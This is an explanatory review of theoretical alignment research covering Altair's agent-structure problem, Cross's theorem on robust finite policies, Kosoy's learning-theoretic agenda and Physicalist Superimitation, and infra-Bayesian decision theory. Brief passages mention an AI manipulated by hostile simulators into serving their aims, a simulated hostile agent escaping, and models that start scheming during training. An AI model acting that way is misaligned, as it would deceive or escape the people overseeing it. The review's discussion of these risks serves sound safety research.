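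The limit on length, *n*, must be large enough to include at least one real agent. The performance threshold, *r*, must be chosen more carefully. Only 2ᵗ action sequences are possible in *t* steps, so a high enough threshold would eliminate every policy. Altair therefore replaces *r* with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance.

Finally, struct(π) measures how agent-like a policy's structure is, from 0 to 1. An ideal agent scores 1, and a look-up table perhaps 0. The hoped-for theorem is that every policy that passes the filter satisfies

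struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*).

If ε were 0.2, every remaining policy would have a score of at least 0.8. If ε were always 1, the statement would be true but useless. Altair would like ε to approach zero as policies run for longer and come closer to ideal performance. (The formula in the post sends δ to infinity, which must be a slip, since δ is a shortfall and should go to zero.) Someone could then use a model's number of parameters, running time and performance to calculate the least agent structure it could have.

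Altair says that this is not yet a conjecture, because most of its objects, including ENV, POL, perf, len and struct, have a type but no definition. Expected utility is the natural choice for perf, although Altair suspects that a ranking of the environment's states might be enough. Struct is probably the hardest to define. It would have to detect a world model, a planning module and values inside an arbitrary program without using the program's performance as evidence, which would make the theorem circular. The theorem might also be false, since Altair allows that some policies may reach perfect performance with no agent structure.

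One weaker result Altair suggests aiming for is that policies that perform well contain a model of their environment. A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 is a step toward this result. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains the theorem with a game in which a computer secretly picks a random five-bit string and the player enters one too. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the secret string. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible. A player who knows nothing about the secret string can lower the output's entropy only from 5 bits to 4.94, while one who sees the whole string can lower it to zero. According to the theorem, a policy that reduces entropy by *n* bits more than the best uninformed policy could must have at least *n* bits of information about the environment. The post treats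 such information as probably necessary for a world model, but not sufficient.

### The giant look-up table

The giant look-up table is the main hard case for any theorem of this kind. With one-bit observations, a table that covers every history of up to *t* steps needs 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 2 rows:

| Steps | Rows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million |
| 30 | about 2.1 billion |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

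Even if each row uses only one bit, to store the action, a gigabyte can hold the complete table for 31 steps but not for 32. Altair's limit on description length therefore excludes complete tables once the policies have run for long enough. This argument works only if the environments are varied enough to produce most of the possible histories. With ten deterministic environments, a deterministic policy would meet at most ten histories at each step, and a small table would cover them all.

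In *Ruling out lookup tables*, Alfred Harwood (2025) worked out how many tests are needed to show that a program is not a lookup table. A table can be compressed by giving its most common entries the shortest codes, but a table with *m* entries still needs at least *m*·H(P) bits, where P describes how often each entry occurs and H is entropy. Suppose a program of a million bits seems to add a thousand zeros to whatever it receives. If every entry is different, a million bits can hold about 63,000 entries. Each test uses one entry for the input and one for the output, so about 31,500 correct answers show that the program is not a lookup table, though they don't show that it will get the next answer right.

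Harwood calls this a "very weak" selection theorem. Commenters pointed out that many programs are partly tables. For instance, to square the last digit of a number, a program could calculate the digit and look up its square in a ten-row table. Harwood replied that such a program still captures something important about the function, because it doesn't store every case. That is fair, but it means the limit on length excludes only pure tables and allows everything between a table and an agent.

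Altair's other way to exclude tables is to require robustness. A finite table has no rows for situations its designer left out, so it should do badly when the class of environments grows, while an agent may be able to generalise. Robustness doesn't depend on the choice of measure for program length, but it is harder to check. Developers know how large a trained network is, whereas no finite set of tests can establish how a policy will do as the class of environments keeps growing.

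Flint's tangled agent would probably pass both filters, because its code is short and it should cope with new environments about as well as the agent it imitates. It wastes computing time, but Altair's formalism does not limit computing time.

### Cross's theorem on robust policies

Winter Cross, a research fellow at Dovetail, used robustness to prove a first result about structure in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026). The setting comes partly from Altair and partly from work by Richens and colleagues on world models. Cross uses a sequence of finite environments, each containing the one before, instead of a fixed class of environments. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its chances of success over all pairs of starting state and goal. Its robustness is how fast that sum grows as the environments get larger.

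The policies are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each automaton reads the goal and the history as a string of symbols, changing state with each symbol, and the state it ends in determines the action. A look-up table policy lists actions for finitely many inputs and takes one default action for all others.

Cross first shows that a look-up table is no more robust than its default action. A finite table can cover only finitely many pairs of starting state and goal. From any other pair, the policy never reaches an input in its table, so it behaves as if it had no table. Suppose that always going left succeeds for about 1,000 of the first million pairs and about 10,000 of the first hundred million. Adding a table that succeeds for 1,000 pairs raises these totals to at most 2,000 and 11,000. A policy that succeeds for half the pairs would reach 500,000 and 50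 million.

A policy that is more robust than every default action therefore can't be a look-up table. It must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs, since otherwise one action would cover all but finitely many inputs and the policy would be a table. For each of these actions, some of the inputs must be longer than the number of states in the automaton. If there are 50 states, an input of 50 symbols or more must return the automaton to a state it has already visited, so its path contains a cycle. Cross concludes that the automaton has at least two distinct "classifying" cycles, one for each action. A table needs only one, at the default state where all unlisted inputs end up.

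"Distinct" cycles can follow the same loop here. For example, an automaton that alternates between two states, giving one action after an even number of symbols and another after an odd number, has only one loop. It has two classifying cycles only if cycles count as different when they end in states with different actions.

The theorem is also uninformative in some environments. Cross compares growth rates in big O notation, which ignores constant factors. If the policy of always going left succeeds for a tenth of all pairs, its total grows as fast as any policy's can, so no policy counts as more robust.

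Cross has extended the result to automata with a simple form of unlimited memory and to other kinds of growing environment. Cross describes the cycles as a way of using patterns that many inputs share, but acknowledges that they are still far from agent structure. For example, a policy that takes one action when its input ends in 0 and another when it ends in 1 has both cycles, yet it ignores everything except the last symbol. Cross suggests that deriving a world model, a search process or a representation of values would take stronger assumptions about the environment.

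## The learning-theoretic agenda as a complete program

Altair and Cross ask when a policy that performs well must also have the structure of an agent. For Vanessa Kosoy, recognising agents is one of five problems that a general theory has to solve, and the theory is a step towards an AI design that can be proved aligned under stated assumptions. Her learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is therefore a program rather than a single tool. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, addresses AIXI's defects, and is meant to end in an alignment protocol called Physicalist Superimitation.

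AIXI is a natural starting point because it already formalises how an intelligent agent learns, prefers simple explanations and plans. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists five key problems with this picture:

- computational limits: AIXI is uncomputable, while real agents have little time and memory;
- frequentist guarantees: AIXI does well on average over many possible environments, but perhaps not in the real one;
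- value ontology: AIXI's rewards depend only on its own observations;
- Cartesian privilege: AIXI describes the whole universe from its own point of view;
- descriptive agent theory: AIXI shows what an ideal agent would do, but not which real systems are agents.

### Computational limits

Limiting the running time of the programs that AIXI considers typically makes the agent computable but still far too slow to use. Efficient learning algorithms exist for Markov decision processes with few states, but a realistic model of the world has an enormous number. A room with a hundred objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible states. The efficient algorithms also usually do not give more weight to simple explanations, and they assume that the agent can undo any mistake.

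Kosoy is looking for something in between, which she calls a frugal universal prior. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to its hypotheses before it has seen anything. This one would favour simple hypotheses and include sophisticated models of the real world, but every hypothesis in it would have a structure that makes good plans feasible to find. Nobody has found a way to write down such a prior, but Kosoy thinks it plausible that neural networks such as transformers already learn according to one.

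### Guarantees for the real environment

By definition, AIXI has the best possible weighted-average performance across all computable environments. A frequentist guarantee is stronger because it requires an agent's performance to approach the best possible in every environment of some class. Kosoy wants such guarantees partly because we live in only one universe, and partly because they show how much data an agent needs. Anyone who plans to have an AI system learn human values should know whether it could do so in a reasonable time. Human abilities also suggest that such guarantees exist, since evolution selected people for tasks like gathering berries and escaping lions, yet their descendants can design rockets.

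Traps are the first obstacle. Suppose AIXI faces Kosoy's pair of environments with opposite traps, and gives a weight of 60% to the first, where A is the right action, and 40% to the second, where B is. It takes A, which is the best choice given those weights, but if it is in the second environment, its regret grows by 1 with every step. A regret bound is useful only if it grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and no such bound can cover both environments.

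One commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that people deal with traps all the time by building a model that predicts the danger and testing it at little risk, for example by poking a strange object with a stick. One of Kosoy's research directions, the Expanding Safety Envelope, formalises much the same idea. The agent starts with some actions it knows are safe, uses them to discover more, and is compared only with the best policy that sticks to discoverable safe actions. If a third action, C, gave a reward of 0.3 per step and eventually revealed which of A and B was the trap, the agent could take C first and lose little. The original example has only A and B, so the agent has no safe way to find out which is the trap. Kosoy concludes that the fault lies in what the usual guarantees demand, not in the agent.

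Password games cause trouble even without traps. Kosoy starts from a bound that seems reasonable to hope for:

regret ≤ c · K^α · D^β · T^γ, with γ < 1.

Here K is the length of the environment's shortest description, D is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another, T is the number of steps, and c and the exponents are constants. The idea is that an environment with a short description contains little to learn, so an agent should learn it quickly.

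An agent that tries 20-bit passwords one by one needs about 524,000 guesses on average, which take about ten million steps. After that many steps, its expected regret is about three-quarters of the time elapsed. To compare this with the bound, let c, α and β be 1 and γ be ½, and let K and D both be roughly the number of digits:

| Password length | Average guesses | Regret the bound allows | Expected regret |
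|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 524,000 | 1.3 million | 7.9 million |
| 40 bits | 550 billion | 7.5 billion | 16 trillion |

Larger constants would make the bound hold for 20 bits, but not for every length, because the number of guesses doubles with each extra digit while K and D grow only in proportion to the length. Kosoy proposes separating the structured information in an environment from the random information. The rules of the game have a structure that an agent can learn, but the digits are random, and an agent can find them only by brute force. A fair standard would therefore treat them more like a die roll than like something the agent failed to work out.

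The remaining obstacle is nonrealizability, where the true environment is not among the hypotheses the agent considers. An agent with limited computing power can only consider hypotheses simple enough for it to compute with, and the world is much more complicated than those. Other agents make this worse. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, her simulation never finishes. Reflective oracles avoid the loop, but only if all the agents use the same oracle, as though someone had designed them to be compatible. Kosoy's main answer to nonrealizability is infra-Bayesianism, whose hypotheses can leave parts of the world unspecified.

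### Values, physics and real agents

AIXI's utility depends on what it observes, but many agents have goals about things they can't observe. Someone might want fewer people to have malaria but never visit a country where it occurs. A common workaround assigns each observation the expected value of the hidden quantity. Suppose that, given a report of zero cases, there is a 90% chance that malaria is gone and a 10% chance that the reporting system has broken down and malaria persists. If a world without malaria is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, the report is worth 0.9. An agent with a perfect guarantee about this number could still be in the world where the reporting has broken down and have achieved nothing. Kosoy therefore wants a theory in which utility functions can refer directly to things beyond an agent's observations. Without one, it is also hard to say what it means for two agents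 with different senses to want the same thing.

**Cartesian privilege** is a problem with how AIXI applies Occam's razor. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are simple. AIXI instead measures the simplicity of a rule that turns its own actions into observations. For a human, this would be like preferring the theory with the simplest equations for the colours that fall on their own retina. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same separation between an agent and its world, and Kosoy cites them as earlier work on the problem.

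One result is an exaggerated belief that one lives in a simulation. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, someone running a simulation has more reason to simulate what Alice sees. An agent like AIXI in Alice's position would therefore give much more weight than Bob to the hypothesis that it lives in a simulation made for it. If the simulators are hostile, an AI that believes in them could end up serving their aims. Kosoy arrived at the whole problem by thinking about an attack of this kind that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described.

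Her response is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which describes the universe by the computations it runs and gives no agent's viewpoint a special place. The original version had an odd consequence, the monotonicity principle: an agent can't assign negative value to the universe running a computation, so it couldn't, for instance, object to a simulation of someone in pain. Kosoy later called this by far the framework's biggest issue and outlined a possible solution. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* now calls this part of the agenda Formal Computational Realism.

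The fifth problem, descriptive agent theory, is closest to Altair's. Kosoy proposes a score for how agentic a policy is, called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). For a given goal and prior, ADAM takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy and subtracts the length of the description of the goal and prior. The policy's score is the largest such difference across all goals and priors.

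Suppose that no program shorter than 900,000 bits can match a certain chess player, and that the goal of winning at chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, including the prior. The score is then at least 900,000 minus 1,000, or 899,000. Subtracting the length of the goal's description blocks the trick that made the twitching creature a perfect maximiser of expected utility. A goal of "do exactly what this policy does" takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so it contributes a score of about zero. Because ADAM depends only on what a policy does, it would give a look-up table the same score as an agent that behaved identically in every situation. Altair's function struct is supposed to distinguish the two.

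A commenter pointed out that a very short program could be an excellent agent by searching through all possible plans for an extremely long time, yet it would score low because so few bits describe it. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and regards this version of ADAM as a toy model. A realistic version would account for running time as well as length. The score would then depend on the frugal universal prior or something like it, which is also an unsolved problem.

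### The directions with priority

The LTA has eighteen numbered research directions. In the funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy names three current priorities: compositional learning theory, metacognitive agents, and situations with several agents. Work on the third relies mostly on infra-Bayesianism.

**Compositional learning theory** is an attempt to find the frugal universal prior. It uses the fact that the world consists of parts, and that different processes happen at different scales of space and time. Suppose a room contains a hundred objects with ten possible states each. If the objects don't affect each other, an agent can learn about each one separately, which gives it a hundred problems of ten states each instead of one with 10¹⁰⁰ states. Real objects do interact, so the difficult part is finding a language that can express limited interactions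 while keeping planning feasible.

One candidate language has only two operations, combining parts that don't interact and stacking slow processes on top of fast ones. An agent can find the best policy for any world described in this language in time polynomial in the length of the description. Stacking also gives instrumental goals a natural meaning, since events at the fast level matter because of what they lead to at the slow level. But the language is still much too limited to describe the real world, and in a later review Kosoy described the wider search as very much open.

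If the theory succeeded, it would solve a large part of the computational problem and might also explain why deep learning works. In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy noted that there are proofs that no algorithm can feasibly learn arbitrary data, even when some neural network would fit the data perfectly. Neural networks nevertheless learn from text, sound and images, so the real world must have some general property that makes it learnable. She suspects this property is compositionality.

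**Metacognitive agents** have a second, internal set of actions and observations, which lets them run programs of their choice and see the outputs. They can then learn about computations in the way that other agents learn about their surroundings. For example, an agent that has run many related programs may notice a pattern and use it to predict the output of a program that would take too long to run.

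This helps with traps because running a program is usually harmless, even if acting in the world is not. If an agent's prior over environments is too complicated for it to calculate the best plan, it can treat questions about the prior as programs, run some of them, learn their regularities, and use these to find a plan that is nearly as good. This addresses the computational difficulty of planning around traps, which is extreme even when there are only a few small environments to consider. It still doesn't tell the agent which of Kosoy's two environments it is in, because calculation can't supply that information.

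Hypotheses about computations can also be about learning itself, so the agent could use what it discovers to improve its own learning algorithm. Kosoy hopes this will give a mathematical account of recursive self-improvement. Logical induction, MIRI's result on assigning probabilities to unproved statements, addresses some of the same problems, but it concerns only beliefs, not success at achieving goals. It also guarantees good results only in the long run, with no useful estimate of how long that is.

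The assumption that running a program is harmless has exceptions. For instance, a program might exploit a hardware flaw or simulate a hostile agent that escapes. The framework is also at an early stage. Kosoy's *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025) listed metacognitive agents among the topics that newcomers could work on, in projects that would typically explain an existing idea more rigorously.

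### Physicalist Superimitation

In a discussion on *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* about what a powerful AI should be allowed to do, Kosoy wrote that the one thing she would have to know in advance is that her AI is aligned. Her evidence would be a lot of detailed mathematical theory, with its assumptions checked by computational experiments and by other sciences. Physicalist Superimitation is her candidate for the design that such a theory would be about. An ordinary imitator copies what a person does. A superimitator works out what the person is trying to achieve and does it much better. In its simplest form, the protocol has these steps:

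1. Take each hypothesis about the universe in the AI's prior, and use physicalism to work out which computations the universe is running.
2. Use ADAM to find out which of those computations are agents.
3. Pick out the user from among the agents by looking at cause and effect. If the AI starts up in a room with one person, who reads its screen while it watches through a camera, no other agent influences it and responds to it so directly.
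4. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
5. Infer the user's utility function from the user's past, before the AI had any influence. The AI then has no incentive to change what the user wants.
6. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all the remaining hypotheses, using each hypothesis's own user to judge the outcome there.

As an example of the last step, suppose the AI must build either a garden or a pool. One hypothesis has a weight of 0.6, and its user values the garden at 10 and the pool at 4. Another has a weight of 0.3, and its user values the garden at 0 and the pool at 10. A third, with a weight of 0.1, has no user, so the AI ignores it. The garden scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the pool scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.4, so the AI builds the garden. A fuller version of the protocol also infers what each possible user believes and then calculates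 a compromise between them.

These steps specify what the AI should optimise, but they are not an algorithm anyone could run. Kosoy calls the protocol informal, and most of its steps rest on unfinished mathematics. Steps 1 and 2 need completed versions of physicalism and ADAM. Step 3 needs the right threshold for what counts as an agent, and a room that contains no other agents.

Readers disproved a conjecture Kosoy had made for step 5, that if an ideal agent's policy is optimal for two utility functions, these must be essentially the same. One counterexample changes the utility only for histories that follow an action the agent never takes, which makes no difference to its behaviour. Kosoy agreed and suggested ways to repair the conjecture. She also acknowledges a tension in the idea of superimitation. An AI could presumably infer someone's goals exactly only if that person pursued them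 perfectly, which would leave the AI nothing to improve. With an imperfect person, errors in the inferred goals may cancel out the benefit of better planning. Metacognition offers a partial answer, because an AI with faster hardware could outdo the user by running more computations.

Kosoy hopes to prove that the AI approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. If the AI starts from those beliefs and gathers more evidence, it will reach better conclusions, which the user would also have reached from the same evidence. The part of the proof about beliefs depends on an informal conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, come to agree. Agents like AIXI need not agree, as the example of Alice and Bob showed. Even if the conjecture is true, it applies only if humans are physicalist agents,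 or close enough to them, and Kosoy says this is unclear.

Her case for the LTA doesn't depend on this protocol. She expects the theory to help analyse other proposals too, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. Her spouse, Marcus Ogren, made a similar point in a review that disclosed their relationship. Ogren values the protocol mainly as evidence that basic questions about agency can lead to new alignment proposals, and thinks that individual parts of it could be useful even if nobody builds a provably aligned AI.

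### Does every fundamental question matter?

People often ask Kosoy why a particular problem, such as Cartesian privilege, matters for alignment. She answers that every fundamental question about agency is relevant, because any AI we might design either has or lacks a given aspect of intelligent agency that we don't understand. If the AI lacks it, the AI is probably too weak to protect humanity. If the AI has it, we don't know how or why, and the AI is probably unaligned.

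The first half depends on what we need an AI to do. Kosoy told Petillo that building harmless systems is not enough, since a program that does nothing is harmless. She says we need systems powerful enough to defend us against dangerous ones, which she thinks requires superhuman modelling of the world and long-term planning. This rules out an AI that can't plan, but it doesn't clearly rule out one that is excellent at finding security flaws and lacks a good theory of its own place in the universe. Researchers at MIRI have discussed using the least advanced AI that could prevent a catastrophe, and they would count its lack of some abilities as an advantage. Kosoy disagrees because she thinks a full superintelligence would be easier to align, through something like Physicalist Superimitation. Her defence of the premise therefore relies partly on the success of her own program.

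The second half rests on the claim that alignment is a small target, so overlooking any significant phenomenon will probably make us miss. The claim is most convincing for phenomena that affect what an AI wants or believes. If nobody understands how a system's goals carry over from its observations to the outside world, it would take luck to get those goals right. But an unexplained method of storing memories efficiently might not affect the system's goals at all. Limiting the premise to "significant" phenomena makes it plausible but leaves the original question open, because someone still has to show that a particular problem is significant.

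The dilemma also leaves out intermediate cases. An AI may have an ability to some degree, and its designers may partly understand that ability, as with most technology. How much understanding is enough would then depend on the ability and the consequences of an error.

The argument still gives a good reason to look for gaps across the whole theory of agents, and not only where problems have already appeared. It doesn't establish that every gap matters equally or give an order in which to fill them. It also sets a demanding standard for the LTA itself, because even if Kosoy solved four of her five problems, the dilemma would still apply to the fifth.

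### Time and neural networks

Even sympathetic readers doubt that the theory will be ready in time. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic that the LTA leads to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive soon enough, since most of the work was still ahead. In the interview with Petillo, she responded to this concern by saying she expected AI that threatens human existence to be multiple decades away. She added that if governments slow AI down, that would only give researchers more time, and she thinks theory is the most important use of it.

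AI has advanced so quickly since then that the first answer is hard to rely on. The second doesn't depend on a forecast, but it works only if somebody can secure the extra time. Reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also raised the possibility that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. One saw this as a reason to prefer other agendas. Another asked what those automated researchers would work on, and suggested Kosoy's problems. Those problems are well suited to automated research when they are stated as exact conjectures, but much of the list isn't yet, and automated proofs help less when the difficulty is finding the right definition.

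The other common objection is that the theory may not describe trained neural networks, which are the systems people actually build. Kosoy admits that deep learning has no good mathematical theory, and gives this as the reason it is not her focus. She also wants a theory that covers humans, because an AI that learns human values needs a model of the people it learns from. She sees three ways in which her work could still be useful:

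- someone develops a theory of deep learning, and researchers combine it with the theory of agents;
- the theory leads to new algorithms that replace deep learning and are easier to understand;
- engineers build systems by analogy with simple algorithms that have proofs, much as deep Q-learning is a neural-network version of a simple method, Q-learning, that has a mathematical theory.

The first route needs a theory that nobody has, and the second needs algorithms that can compete with the most successful method in the field. The third is the easiest, but it loses most of the value of a proof because the guarantee covers the simple algorithm, not the system people use.

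UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has called for theory for predicting when a model in training is likely to start scheming, or which learning-rate schedule would push it towards harmful behaviour. The LTA has no results that would allow such predictions. Kosoy thinks it is reasonable for alignment researchers to work on deep learning theory, but gives it low priority, partly because universities already study it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable before anyone knows how to align it.

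## Infra-Bayesianism: deciding with sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's main answer to nonrealizability, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis of an ordinary Bayesian learner must give a probability for every possible observation, and the learner's guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses is true. The learner can't ensure this by considering every environment, because the "no-free-lunch" theorems of learning theory rule that out, as Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*.

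A policy can have low regret across a broad range of hypotheses and still do badly in an environment outside that range. David Matolcsi (2023) gives an example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. In each round the learner plays action A, with a loss of 0, or action B, with a loss of 1, and then sees a 0 or a 1. All its hypotheses are **bandits**, environments named after slot machines, in which the observation depends only on the latest action and on chance. The policy plays B as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to A when the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin tosses, its total loss averages only 2, and no other bandit raises that average above 2.2. Its regret is therefore low under every hypothesis. But if the observations always alternate, the policy plays B forever and loses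 1 in every round.

Adding the alternating world to the hypotheses leaves the same problem with some other pattern. A learner with a good prior may still learn the predictable part. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a predictor with a prior like AIXI's learns that every second bit is 1, even if the bits in between follow no computable pattern. Matolcsi argues that this shouldn't require a hard theorem, since people learn that a hot stove burns them without having a model of everything else.

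### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A **credal set** is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means it includes its boundary, and "convex" means it includes every mixture of its members. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads, *p*, lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and has no basis for treating some of these values as more likely than others. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent may bet 1 unit at even odds on heads or tails, or abstain. A bet on heads has an expected value of 2*p* − 1, and a bet on tails 1 − 2*p*.

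| Choice | If *p* = 0.4 | If *p* = 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Tails | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The **maximin rule** selects the option with the best worst case, so the agent abstains. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the range would put the chance of heads at 0.55 and bet on heads, expecting to gain 0.1.

The rule is much older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, credit Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who derived it in 1989 from axioms about preferences. These can't be the VNM axioms, because the rule violates independence. If the agent tosses its own fair coin to decide which side to bet on, it wins half the time whatever *p* is, so the mixture is worth 0. That is better than either bet alone, and independence doesn't allow a mixture to be better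 than both of its parts.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

Credal sets cause problems when an agent receives new information. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins $1 whatever it does. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, and bets on red or black to win $1.

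Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. The plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. The plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which has a worst-case probability of 1/3 because there may be no yellow balls. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

The agent learns that the ball is not yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. If the urn has no yellow balls, black has a probability of 2/3 and red 1/3. If all 60 are yellow, the ball must be red. The worst-case probability is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent switches to red and abandons its plan.

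The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping a record of what the agent would have won in the case that did not occur. It replaces each probability distribution with an **a-measure**, which consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. An a-measure gives a payoff *f* the value

λ·E_μ[*f*] + *b*.

For finite problems, an **infradistribution** is a set of a-measures, and the agent judges each policy by the a-measure that gives that policy the lowest value. After an observation, the agent restricts each distribution to the cases that are still possible and adds the expected payoff from the ruled-out cases to *b*. It then rescales the set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1.

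In the urn example, if *Y* of the balls are yellow, the offset is *Y*/90. A bet on black is worth (60 − *Y*)/90 + *Y*/90, which is always 2/3. A bet on red is worth 30/90 + *Y*/90, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan of betting on black.

A drawback of this rule is that an infra-Bayesian agent's response to evidence depends on payoffs in cases it knows did not happen, whereas Bayes' rule keeps beliefs separate from goals. For example, if a yellow ball had paid nothing, the offset would be zero and the agent would bet on red, as it would also have planned to do. The two rules agree when the set has only one member. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, using the first working implementation. Its choices matched a Bayesian agent's exactly in four simple bandits.

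### Regret with incomplete hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian learner has many hypotheses, often called laws, and each assigns a credal set to every action. The learner can put prior weights on the laws, but not on the distributions within a law's credal sets. Researchers picture an opponent named Murphy who knows the learner's policy and, each round, picks whichever permitted distribution will hurt the learner most in the long run.

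**Infra-Bayesian regret** compares the learner with the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true law but not Murphy's choices. If *V** is the highest worst-case reward per round that any action offers under the true law, then the regret after *T* rounds is

R_T = *T*·*V** − (expected total reward).

For the coin, *V** is 0, so an agent that always abstains has no regret, even if the chance of heads is 0.7 throughout and it could have earned 0.4 per round. The standard is higher if the agent's hypotheses also include a narrower law, that the chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.7, and this law is also true. *V** for that law is 0.2, and a low-regret agent has to earn about that much per round.

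Pathak at first expected the definition to build on ordinary regret within each environment. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) give a reason for the weaker standard: in some problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

Laws solve part of the original problem. Suppose the learner incurs a loss of 3 whenever it sees a 1, in addition to the loss of 1 for playing B. If Murphy is free to do anything, it can inflict a loss of 3 per round by always showing a 1. Alternating to trick the learner into playing B inflicts only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per round. Murphy has no reason to alternate, so a low-regret policy can still have that flaw.

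A flawed policy might play B when the 1s appear exactly at the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square. Under a law that requires a 0 at every fourth and every ninth position and leaves the rest open, a learner that always plays A loses at most 2 per round. The flawed policy can lose 2.8, because about 61% of positions are square-free and it also loses 1 per round for playing B. Its regret is high, so a learner with this law can't have the flaw, even though the law describes only part of the pattern. Matolcsi sees this as the main hope of the theory, but nobody has shown how many laws an agent would need for the real world.

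### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $10 in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will leave the transparent one. The environment therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as its actions. Linsefors and three colleagues had shown that standard value-learning agents may never settle on the best policy in such environments. Linsefors proposed their paper as a selection theorem.

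The original infra-Bayesian representation lets Murphy choose the prediction, but gives the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. Murphy therefore always predicts correctly. Taking one box then guarantees $10 and taking both guarantees $1, so the agent takes one.

One reader called this a philosophical shell game, because the theorist adds the impossible cases only to have the agent ignore them. Kosoy replied that newer versions avoid the infinite reward by giving the impossible cases no probability, and that the real test is learning. In repeated games of this kind, an infra-Bayesian learner provably approaches the best reward, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do after impossible observations. She doubts that any learner could succeed without this condition, because an agent that sees something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that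 hypothesis.

Aryal and colleagues let the infradistribution depend directly on the policy. If a predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. Their agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%, which is optimal. But the programmers gave it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also calculates ordinary averages, not worst cases. The experiment therefore supports choosing whole policies rather than single actions, but provides little evidence about credal sets.

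### Theorems and a first implementation

Matolcsi studied the theory for three months and wrote a critical review of it in 2023. He found many definitions and conjectures, but very few properties that theorists could prove for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI. The main results at the time were about learnability, which means that the agent's average regret shrinks to zero as its horizon grows. Any class of infra-Bayesian bandits is learnable, and so is any class of finite-state laws under which the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

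Since then, researchers have proved bounds on how fast regret grows. Kosoy began with bandits whose laws are linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes, and found a learner whose regret grows as √*T*. Appel and Kosoy improved this bound, so that it grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. They also treated robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action lead to a credal set of next states and rewards. With *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes of length *H*, their bound is

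*H*·√(*S*³*AT*),

up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound was *H*²·(*SAT*²)^(1/3), though one factor of *H* came from weaker assumptions about rewards. With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound grows tenfold and the old one about 22-fold.

Their learner makes its forecasts with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis acts as a bettor that profits when the hypothesis is true and the forecasts contradict it. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then profit indefinitely, so the forecasts must come to agree with any true hypothesis and stop overestimating reward.

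This learner is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a special case, in which the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball and both the rewards and the constraints are linear. It repeats one action until the average outcome differs enough from what it has seen before, then updates its estimate and chooses again. The number of updates grows only with the logarithm of *T*. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of about *T*^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to about √*T*. For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, that reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can do better than √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors.

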